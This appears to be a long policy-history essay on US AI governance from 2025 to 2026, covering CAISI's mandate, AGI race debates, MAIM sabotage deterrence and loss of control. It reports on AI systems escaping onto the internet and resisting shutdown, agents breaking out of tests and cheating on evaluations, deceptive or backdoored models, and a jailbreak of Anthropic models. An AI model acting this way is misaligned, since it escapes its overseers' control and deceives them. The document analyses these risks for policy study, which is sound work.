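President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending the requirement that developers report their largest training runs and test results. Three days later he signed a replacement, whose stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). It gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months* reports that agencies also had to identify what they had done under Biden's order, so that the administration could undo it. NIST had publicly traced AISI to that order, which put the institute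 at risk.

Trump's January 2025 order also called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump used "bias" to mean political slant in a model's answers, while Biden's order and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* used it for systems that treated some groups of people worse than others. Work on bias at NIST could therefore mean something different after Trump's order.

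Kelly had left the US AISI by the time Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at a summit in Paris in February. Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations. The same week, Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A Labour government had narrowed its institute's work in much the same way as a Republican one, so American party politics cannot be the whole explanation.

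Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed AISI's name to CAISI on June 3. He complained that officials had long used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators and that CAISI would keep AI systems secure. Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, found this somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

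The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of it concerned faster construction, adoption and exports, but it also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, working with their developers and with agencies that had expertise in weapons and hacking. According to the plan, engineers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes it hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a research program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

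The plan went further than Biden had on synthetic DNA. Institutions that received federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that screened both orders and customers. The government would enforce the rule instead of relying on suppliers' assurances, and suppliers would share information about suspicious customers. Alstott, Murdick and CNAS had all recommended DNA screening.

### What went and what stayed

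The table compares the Biden administration's texts (the 2023 order, AISI's founding tasks and the 2024 memorandum) with those of 2025 (the January order, CAISI's mandate and the Action Plan). SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, reprinted the June 2025 version of CAISI's mandate.

| Subject | Biden, 2023 and 2024 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | "Global AI dominance" |
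| Name of the testing body | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Bias | Prevent discrimination against groups of people | Remove ideological bias |
| Equity | A section of the order on equity and civil rights | NIST to strike diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk guide |
| Privacy | AISI to support AI that preserves privacy | Absent from CAISI's mandate |
| Company reports | Compulsory for the largest models | Voluntary agreements only |
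| Weapons and hacking | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons; nuclear tests at the Energy Department | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons; other agencies help |
| Models acting on their own | "System autonomy" among the test subjects | Absent from the list of test subjects |
| Interpretability and control | Interpretability among the research topics | A research program on both |
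| Hidden behavior | A danger in any powerful model | A danger in adversaries' models |
| Other countries | A network of safety institutes | Resist foreign regulation and dominate international standards |

CAISI's 2025 mandate looks like an edited version of the 2024 memorandum. Biden had made AISI the main government contact for AI companies, and CAISI became industry's "primary point of contact". The memorandum's test subjects were cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which keeps the first three subjects in the same order, drops autonomy and adds the word "demonstrable". Whoever wrote the 2025 version almost certainly had the 2024 wording at hand.

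The treatment of deception changed in a similar way. CAISI has to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, but that instruction doesn't cover an American model that deceives its own developers. CAISI could still test for such deception under a voluntary agreement, because the words "such as" leave its list of risks open, but nobody has instructed it to.

### What the think tanks asked for

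CNAS published its most detailed work on the subject, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, in November 2025, four months after the Action Plan. The title was a reply to Vance, but Egan, Michaels and Withers agreed with much of what he had said. They criticized European regulation at length and warned against rules aimed at speculative dangers. They also thought voluntary cooperation would probably fail as it became more expensive. Google had promised in 2024 to publish its models' capabilities and how outsiders had helped to assess them, but it took more than a month after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a full safety evaluation.

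They argued for acting early partly because safeguards take a long time to build, so a government that waits for complete evidence may not have them ready when the danger arrives. They also repeated Matheny's 2023 argument that an accident could ruin the industry. Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet approvals of new American reactors stopped for more than 30 years. Aviation was their positive example, because federal safety oversight had made passengers willing to fly, though they granted that a plane crash is a much clearer kind of failure than anything AI is likely to produce.

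Egan and colleagues wanted the White House to designate CAISI as the lead agency on AI risks, and Congress to fund it properly and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. They recommended that the White House science office and CAISI prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary measures failed. They also asked for a working group led jointly by the science office and the National Security Council, emergency plans, and regular exercises with companies. Founders Pledge, which had also funded RAND, paid for the report. The report includes loss of control as one of several dangers, but most of its detail is about cyberattacks and biology.

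The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* went much further into alignment. It proposed an enlarged "CAISI+" that would test frontier models for adversarial goals, "such as deception or power-seeking", and fund research on alignment and control. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could bring an urgent threat straight to the National Security Council. The memo put CAISI's 2025 budget at $10 million, about a tenth of its British counterpart's. It proposed $67 million to $155 million a year for CAISI+, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up.

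Part of that money would buy a secure computing facility, because some tests require a copy of the model's weights. The memo suggested 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but with protection at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. A year after RAND published those levels, another organization was already using them to specify a proposed facility.

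The Federation of American Scientists also wrote in the administration's terms. Its *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommended a laboratory alongside CAISI that would "advance exports, protect American leadership, and counter foreign competition". Because an advocate can justify a testing laboratory on either ground, the wording is weak evidence of which danger worries the writer.

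CNAS and the Federation both published after the government had made its main decision, so their proposals cannot have saved AISI in June 2025. The parts that match CAISI's mandate describe what officials had already kept. The parts that asked for more fared badly that year, and CAISI got neither compulsory access to models nor an instruction to test for power-seeking. Older think tank proposals also fared badly. Paul Scharre of CNAS said in 2023 that voluntary commitments must lead to binding rules, but the only binding rule was later eliminated.

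### Did security language save the program or shrink it?

Supporters of the first view can cite the table, which shows that the weapons tests stayed almost word for word after the change of president, while equity and privacy were dropped. CAISI's survival also supports Alstott's 2023 advice that an agency should start with security, on which Americans mostly agreed.

Security language was probably necessary for the testing program to survive, but industry's consent probably mattered as much. Biden had also cited security when he used a defense law to make reporting compulsory, and Trump ended the requirement anyway. The parts of the program that lasted were the ones companies had agreed to. Developers had a practical reason to want CAISI, since they would rather deal with one technically competent office than several agencies without that expertise. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible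 Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed the new name, CAISI, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* and credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public.

The evidence that the focus on security narrowed the program is strong for its written mandate but weaker for its tests. AISI had published no bias tests of frontier models, so Lutnick had none to cancel. Civil rights advocates lost NIST's guidance and official standing, which companies and agencies use to decide what counts as a responsible AI system. That loss mattered, but people worried about catastrophe were not mainly responsible for it. The Trump administration opposed equity programs throughout government and would have removed them from AI policy even if no think tank had mentioned bioweapons.

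The loss for alignment was more specific. An uplift experiment can, at least in principle, demonstrate a bioweapons risk. It is harder to demonstrate that a model will misbehave when unobserved before it has done so, and a mandate for "demonstrable risks" gives evaluators little reason to look. The Action Plan kept alignment as a research topic, but that does not require testing a particular company's model before its release, as the 2024 memorandum had asked.

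### CAISI in 2026

In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad to favor American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Addressing the dangers of American models is at most part of the fourth area.

Government testing has grown. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026 that allow tests before and after release, and CAISI renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISI also evaluates Chinese models. Its first study of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, found them behind the best American models and easier to hijack. It assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and then two versions of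 Z.ai's GLM, according to NIST. The Action Plan had asked for such evaluations, which serve both competition and safety.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI, and the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* keeps the 2025 list of demonstrable risks but replaces "AI" with "SI".

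CAISI's staff have also worked on matters outside its mandate. One research post covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a textbook alignment failure that a standards agency can treat as a measurement problem. CAISI has also published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, a subject close to what CNAS had recommended, and a draft on measuring uplift, which RAND tried to do with mock attackers in 2023. The executive order of June 2026 did not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026), so CAISI can still examine an American model before release only if its developer agrees.

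## Advanced AI as a contest between states, 2024 to 2026

The government's testers want to know what a person could do with a particular model, while strategists have asked what the United States and China would do to each other if either came close to building AGI. Gary Peters raised AGI only in passing, near the end of a Senate hearing in March 2023. Two years later, RAND sent a witness to the Senate to speak solely about AGI.

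### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China, released its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

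They wanted Congress to let agencies sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first. President Biden had used the same law to make companies report on their largest models.

The evidence for such an urgent program was thin. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total compute and AI models, and that China was having "mixed success". It cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, although the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into the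 industry since 2014. It described a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 but no Chinese program to build AGI, a term it used only when recommending that the United States build it.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who advised the chief executive of Palantir, nevertheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Critics compared this claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it had only a handful. The commission also defined AGI inconsistently. The same sentence described it as "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, so the people running the program could not have used the definition to tell when they had finished.

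The idea does not seem to have come from the four think tanks. Ngor Luong of CSET testified at the February 2024 hearing on which the commission drew, but her recommendations, summarized in CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, began with a call for accurate, evidence-based assessments of China's technological power. The CSET research that the commission cited made China look weaker than the commission's recommendation implied. For example, most of the Chinese government's investment funds fell short of their ambitions, and a new Huawei AI chip had improved less than the company advertised. A more likely inspiration is *Situational Awareness*, a widely read June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted that the government would take over the building of AGI. The commission did not credit him,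 so this is a guess based on the timing and the resemblance.

By the end of 2025 Congress had not set up the program. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which put AI to work in the Energy Department's laboratories, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. But the order was meant to speed up scientific research and did not commit the government to building AGI.

### DeepSeek's R1

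On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. It had used chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the first export controls. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

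R1 was better evidence of Chinese ability than anything the commission had cited, but it was weaker evidence of a race between states, since DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund and was giving its model away. DeepSeek's founder had said he wanted to build AGI, but so had the heads of several American companies.

People who already wanted the United States to hurry took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that the American lead was small. A small lead can also be an argument against racing, because a lead that one company can nearly erase within months is unlikely to produce lasting dominance.

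### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a framework for the subject in February 2025. On March 25, Mitre presented it to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, where Matheny had testified two years earlier. Mike Rounds, who had asked Matheny about a pause, was now the chairman.

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the senators to imagine that an AI company had announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of people. He thought AGI was plausible but its timing uncertain, and he wanted the government to plan for it. The table lists his five problems.

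| Problem | What could happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | The first state to get AGI suddenly gains a decisive weapon | A cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back with its own |
| Systemic shifts | AGI gradually changes what makes a country powerful | Forces that search for the enemy gain an advantage over forces that hide |
| Empowered nonexperts | A model becomes a "malicious mentor" | A novice follows its explanations and produces dangerous malware |
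| Artificial entities | An AI system acts as an independent power in the world | A system escapes onto the internet and resists being turned off |
| Instability | The pursuit of AGI itself brings countries closer to war | A government misjudges how near its rival is and attacks first |

On the fourth problem, Mitre told the senators that an AGI might be misaligned and that in the extreme people might lose control of it. He cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's July 2023 testimony to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee, which makes it unusually easy to trace the idea from an AI researcher to RAND and then to the Armed Services Committee. Alstott had mentioned general intelligence only in passing in September 2023, and Biden's executive order had placed loss of control inside a definition.

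The press was more interested in weapons. The Washington Times (2025) opened its story the next day with the "wonder weapons" that RAND had warned lawmakers about.

Mitre gave little support to the idea of a sprint. On systemic shifts, he cited the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Jeffrey Ding had made much the same argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023. In a June 2025 talk summarized in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre added that progress on one problem could make others worse. For example, a government that rushed to get a wonder weapon first would alarm its rivals and have less time to check whether its own system was misaligned.

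In July 2025 Predd and his RAND colleague Matan Chorev took the argument to a wider readership in *Foreign Affairs* with *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025). They noted that the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had each upended a president's plans, although officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind them. They asked security leaders to prepare for an AI crisis this decade, whether or not those leaders expected AGI.

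A government that prepares for the worst because nobody can settle the forecasts still has to choose which worst case to prepare for. It will want to speed up AI development if it assumes the worst about China's progress, but slow down if it assumes the worst about controlling AGI.

In RAND exercises, participants played officials responding to news of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Securitization theorists would recognize this pattern, in which belief in a decisive race made exceptional measures seem reasonable.

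### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known strategic proposal, "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), came from outside the think tanks. Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt wrote it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 organized a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Wang ran Scale AI at the time, a data company with Pentagon contracts that had taken out a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. Schmidt had chaired NSCAI, which wanted the United States to win the competition with China.

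In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advised against an open race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which goes well beyond most definitions of AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared that a government with sole control of superintelligence could overturn the balance of power. They expected rivals to distrust any promise to use it peacefully and to act before it was ready. They therefore thought that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke an attack, since a program of that size would be hard to hide and easy to hit.

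Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja later set out the reasoning more fully in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They see the greatest danger in what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. A country that reached this point might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. It would also be letting AI systems design their successors with little human supervision, which is when Hendrycks and Khoja think people are most likely to lose control. Both risks would give rivals, and even allies, a reason to stop that country.

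In the resulting standoff, Hendrycks and colleagues argue, each power holds back because it expects the others to disable any project that threatens them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their ladder of escalation runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centers. To keep a crisis under control, they want governments to explain the ladder to one another in advance, build data centers far from cities and eventually accept inspections.

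MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, since a country that attacks first will lose its own cities. Under MAIM, countries act before they are attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They hope it will last only some years, until countries can agree on something more stable.

### Would the threat work?

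RAND responded within about a week with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which examined MAIM and its implications for AI policy. Other analysts followed. The debate has largely been about whether a government could detect a dangerous project in advance, whether sabotage would deter it, and whether the two sides could stop once they started.

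Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI development is hard to hide because it requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think security at most AI companies is so poor that a capable government can find out what is going on inside. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence is too unreliable to base a preventive attack on. Satellites can show how much electricity and cooling a data center has, but it is much harder to learn whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

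Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This second point is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but a weaker defense of MAIM as a solution, because a government that cannot see its rival's project does not know when to carry out its threat.

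MAIM also conflicts with RAND's work on model theft, because RAND wants companies to keep out the foreign governments whose access MAIM depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only missiles would be left as a threat, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. An American company that reached RAND's highest security level could therefore leave China to choose between threatening a missile strike and letting the project continue.

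Sabotage could stop an AI project without deterring a country from attempting one. Rehman and colleagues observe that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of attack gives it little reason not to try. Suppose a government has a probability p of finishing before anyone stops it, success is worth V, and sabotage does harm C beyond the loss of the project. Racing is worthwhile if pV is greater than (1 − p)C. When C is close to zero, that is true at almost any odds. Even with only a one in ten chance of success, C would have to exceed a ninth of V to make the attempt unattractive, and V in this case is supposed to be dominance over every other country. Nuclear deterrence differs because C includes the destruction of the country's own cities.

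Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. They argue that its government would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, might choose less risky research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These effects raise C somewhat, but they would only slow a rival, which is less than the deterrence the name implies.

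Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the stakes are as high as MAIM assumes. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could probably steal an American superintelligence to stay competitive, and that countries could probably protect their nuclear weapons well enough to still be able to retaliate. If so, a country that fell behind in AI would have less reason to risk a war. Wildeford and Delaney also point to the small gap between American and Chinese AI as evidence against a decisive lead, and skeptics could draw the same lesson from R1. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could quickly turn a small gap into a huge one.

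The case for limited escalation is the weakest part of the proposal. Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early, and Mazarr doubts that anyone would believe the threat. Iran is a poor guide because, unlike China, it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when its facilities were attacked. A president who ordered a strike on Chinese data centers would be relying on Beijing to see it as a step on an agreed escalation ladder and not escalate further.

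Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion, which they define as fully autonomous research, and agree that "AGI" would be useless as a red line. They think a threat can work without a precise threshold, as when American generals hint at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But a power outage across half of the United States would be obvious, while research inside a company becomes automated gradually. At a May 2025 Council on Foreign Relations panel, *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that AI companies had already automated large chunks of themselves, and that many of his colleagues were writing three or four times as much code as before. Two governments could disagree in good faith about when such automation had become a recursion.

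*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests MAIM against the usual conditions for deterrence and identifies changes it would need. MIRI wants AI development to stop, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium backed by airstrikes on illegal data centers. The paper assumes that outsiders can monitor progress toward smarter-than-human AI and interrupt it in time. So people worried mainly about misalignment and people worried mainly about China have made proposals that depend on the same ability to monitor data centers.

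The critics are more convincing on whether MAIM would be stable, at least while inspections do not exist. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they describe the temptation to interfere. At the same panel, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who was not defending MAIM, said that uncertainty about who was winning might tempt governments into "not-so-smart things" if they thought they had a brief chance to stop a rival.

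### Alternatives from RAND and CNAS

RAND later produced a series of proposals for avoiding a crisis. Mazarr's relies on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, collected essays by political scientists and the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). One contributor, James Fearon, is known for explaining how a country that expects to grow weaker may start a war because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its own future strength. The fear behind MAIM is an example of this problem.

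In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a different lesson from the Cold War. They propose making the AI industry resilient, so that the United States can absorb trouble on the way to AGI without falling behind or feeling forced to strike. The approach resembles Wohlstetter's advice on protecting the Air Force's bombers, and it would remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

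In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries compete over a long period for the net benefits of AI, meaning the gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages those risks well can therefore do better than one that builds the most advanced system. Like Matheny in 2023, Jackson justifies caution as a way to compete.

CNAS published its main study, Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, in August 2026. *Superpowers and AGI* separates the phases in which AGI might emerge and examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence in each. CNAS (2026) introduced it by observing that people had paid immense attention to whether companies would achieve AGI and much less to how it would affect competition with China. That was truer of 2023 than of 2026, given how much RAND had published in the meantime. Stokes treats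 the link between AGI and national power as a question, whereas the 2024 commission had assumed the answer.

### Is there a race to win?

The case for racing assumes that China is trying to build AGI, that whoever gets it first can keep others from catching up, and that the lead would bring power over them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for the second assumption when he wrote that AI systems can help make smarter ones, so a temporary lead might become "a durable advantage". If he is right, a government could regret waiting even if the danger had seemed unlikely. The White House used the language of a race in the title of its July 2025 action plan.

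Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden, rejected the idea of an AI race in a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, circulated as QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He argued that the United States and China are following different paths, with no single finish line. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, criticizes Washington's belief that it can "lock in" its advantages in chips, cloud computing and frontier models. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* traces the mistake to the atomic bomb and the space race, which had clear moments of success.

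A related objection is that a country may be unable to defend a breakthrough. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither side is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate, partly because researchers have become more skeptical of a sudden takeoff. AI's rapid progress in 2026 makes that skepticism harder to justify. But a country that made a breakthrough would still have to protect it from spies as capable as those in RAND's studies.

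*Against racing to AGI* goes furthest. It argues that even if winning were possible, a race would raise the risk of nuclear war and leave too little time to make the technology safe, so each country would do better to cooperate. The weakness of this position is that each country would need some confidence that the other was cooperating too.

These disagreements have become heated enough that RAND has tried to mediate. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn what they call polarized debates into work on concrete strategies. The government's reports and orders have mostly kept the language of winning. Strategists at the defense think tanks have produced some of the most detailed arguments against a race, though their field might have been expected to encourage one.

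### Trump and Xi in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, the commission called for a Manhattan Project-style AI program.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had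 agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment.

The incident channel is the most useful of these steps for the dangers Mitre and Segal described. If an AI system ran out of control, or a data center failed for no obvious reason, officials could use the channel to ask whether it was an accident before assuming sabotage, even if they disagreed about who was ahead.

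The talks weaken the claim that negotiating is pointless because China will never discuss limits. The race premise could still be true, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated about missiles while building more of them. Matheny's doubts about verification also remain, because the 2026 statements contain nothing that either country could check. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept inspections only when the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to. So far the two governments have started talking without declaring such a threat, but they are still far from inspections.

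## Loss of control as a security problem, 2026

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND warned senators that an AI system might escape onto the internet and resist being turned off. At the time, this had not happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of AI companies' tests and reached real computers. Think tanks could then write about incidents as well as scenarios. They had mostly treated AI as a weapon that people might use, but now they began to treat the AI system itself as the attacker.

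In June, before most of that writing appeared, the US government took its most drastic step yet against frontier AI, in response to a case of possible misuse.

### Preparing for an attacker that is not a person

RAND began with emergency planning. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues classed loss of control with other unintended failures that could spread through essential services. Emergency managers prepare for hurricanes and blackouts in much the same way regardless of who or what causes them, so loss of control fits their work better than it fits counterterrorism.

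Three months later RAND reported on an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which Predd and colleagues ran four times. Participants played the cabinet-level Principals Committee of the National Security Council after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. They had to work out what the attack meant for American security, weigh the possible responses and recommend one to the president. The AI agents took the role a hostile state would normally have in such a game.

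In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit that also works on ransomware and nuclear command systems, published *AI Loss of Control Risk*. The paper applies "indications and warning", a method from the intelligence agencies in which analysts decide in advance what signs they would expect before an attack, such as troops moving toward a border, and then watch for them. Jason Matheny had told senators in 2023 that AI gave intelligence analysts none of their usual signs. IST proposed signs for loss of control and graded its severity. At Level 5, the worst, control mechanisms have failed, corrections no longer work, and people have few ways to contain large-scale harm.

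IST expected loss of control to happen gradually, as models gained influence over social, economic and official decisions. The method depends on that forecast, because a warning helps only if there is time to act on it.

In March 2026, CNAS was still treating agents mainly as software to be secured. Its researchers wrote in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), sent to CAISI that month, that "the core challenge is trust". They pointed out that many of the problems were old, such as checking inputs, monitoring actions and limiting access, but that it was new for agents to work for long periods without supervision and deal with one another. Less than eight months later, the same researchers published a report on agents that nobody could switch off.

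### Eighteen days in June

On Friday, June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the company now needed a license to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere. The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg reported its contents. The fullest policy account is *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) by Martijn Rasser, who once ran CNAS's technology program. According to Rasser, the restriction extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30.

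The order followed a 24-hour scramble. Amazon security researchers had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rasser writes that it is still unclear exactly what the researchers found, whether anyone else checked it, and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern."

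Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so its motives are hard to judge from outside, as are the administration's. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models, and Under Secretary Emil Michael had called Amodei "a liar". Rasser thinks an objective observer could suspect personal animosity, but he does not base his argument on that.

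Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that had prompted CSET's first letter to Commerce. Under its "deemed export" rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. It is disputed whether a foreigner who merely uses a model has received any technology. According to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a prompt into a model on American servers. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal authority.

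Lutnick's letter also went well beyond CSET's recommendations, since Carrick Flynn had advised against controls on general-purpose software. The rule that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it would not have treated each foreign user's access as an export.

Rasser's account of the decision mentions no think tank. The claim passed from a company's researchers to its chief executive, then to one cabinet secretary and then another. Securitization theorists would easily recognize this as securitization, since a few officials accepted a threat as grave and used an emergency measure without any public procedure.

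Rasser proposes a permanent agency, set up by law, to review the security of AI models. He wants Congress to give it new legal powers designed for emergencies, enough money and staff, safeguards against capture by industry, and a way to recognize allied countries' reviews. The agency's remedies should be in proportion to the problem. For a jailbreak, it might set a deadline for fixing the flaw, or make the company block one dangerous use in the meantime. Lutnick had no such middle option under export controls, and CAISI could not provide one because it has no power to order changes.

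One objection is that industry would capture the agency or a president would politicize it. Rasser answers that June was already a case of capture, since one company's unchecked claim had determined what another company could sell. He would apply the same process to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Meta. This is a good answer on capture but less convincing on politics, because a hostile administration that controlled the new agency could repeat the June shutdown with firmer legal backing. Much would depend on how well Congress protected the agency's staff from the White House.

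### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

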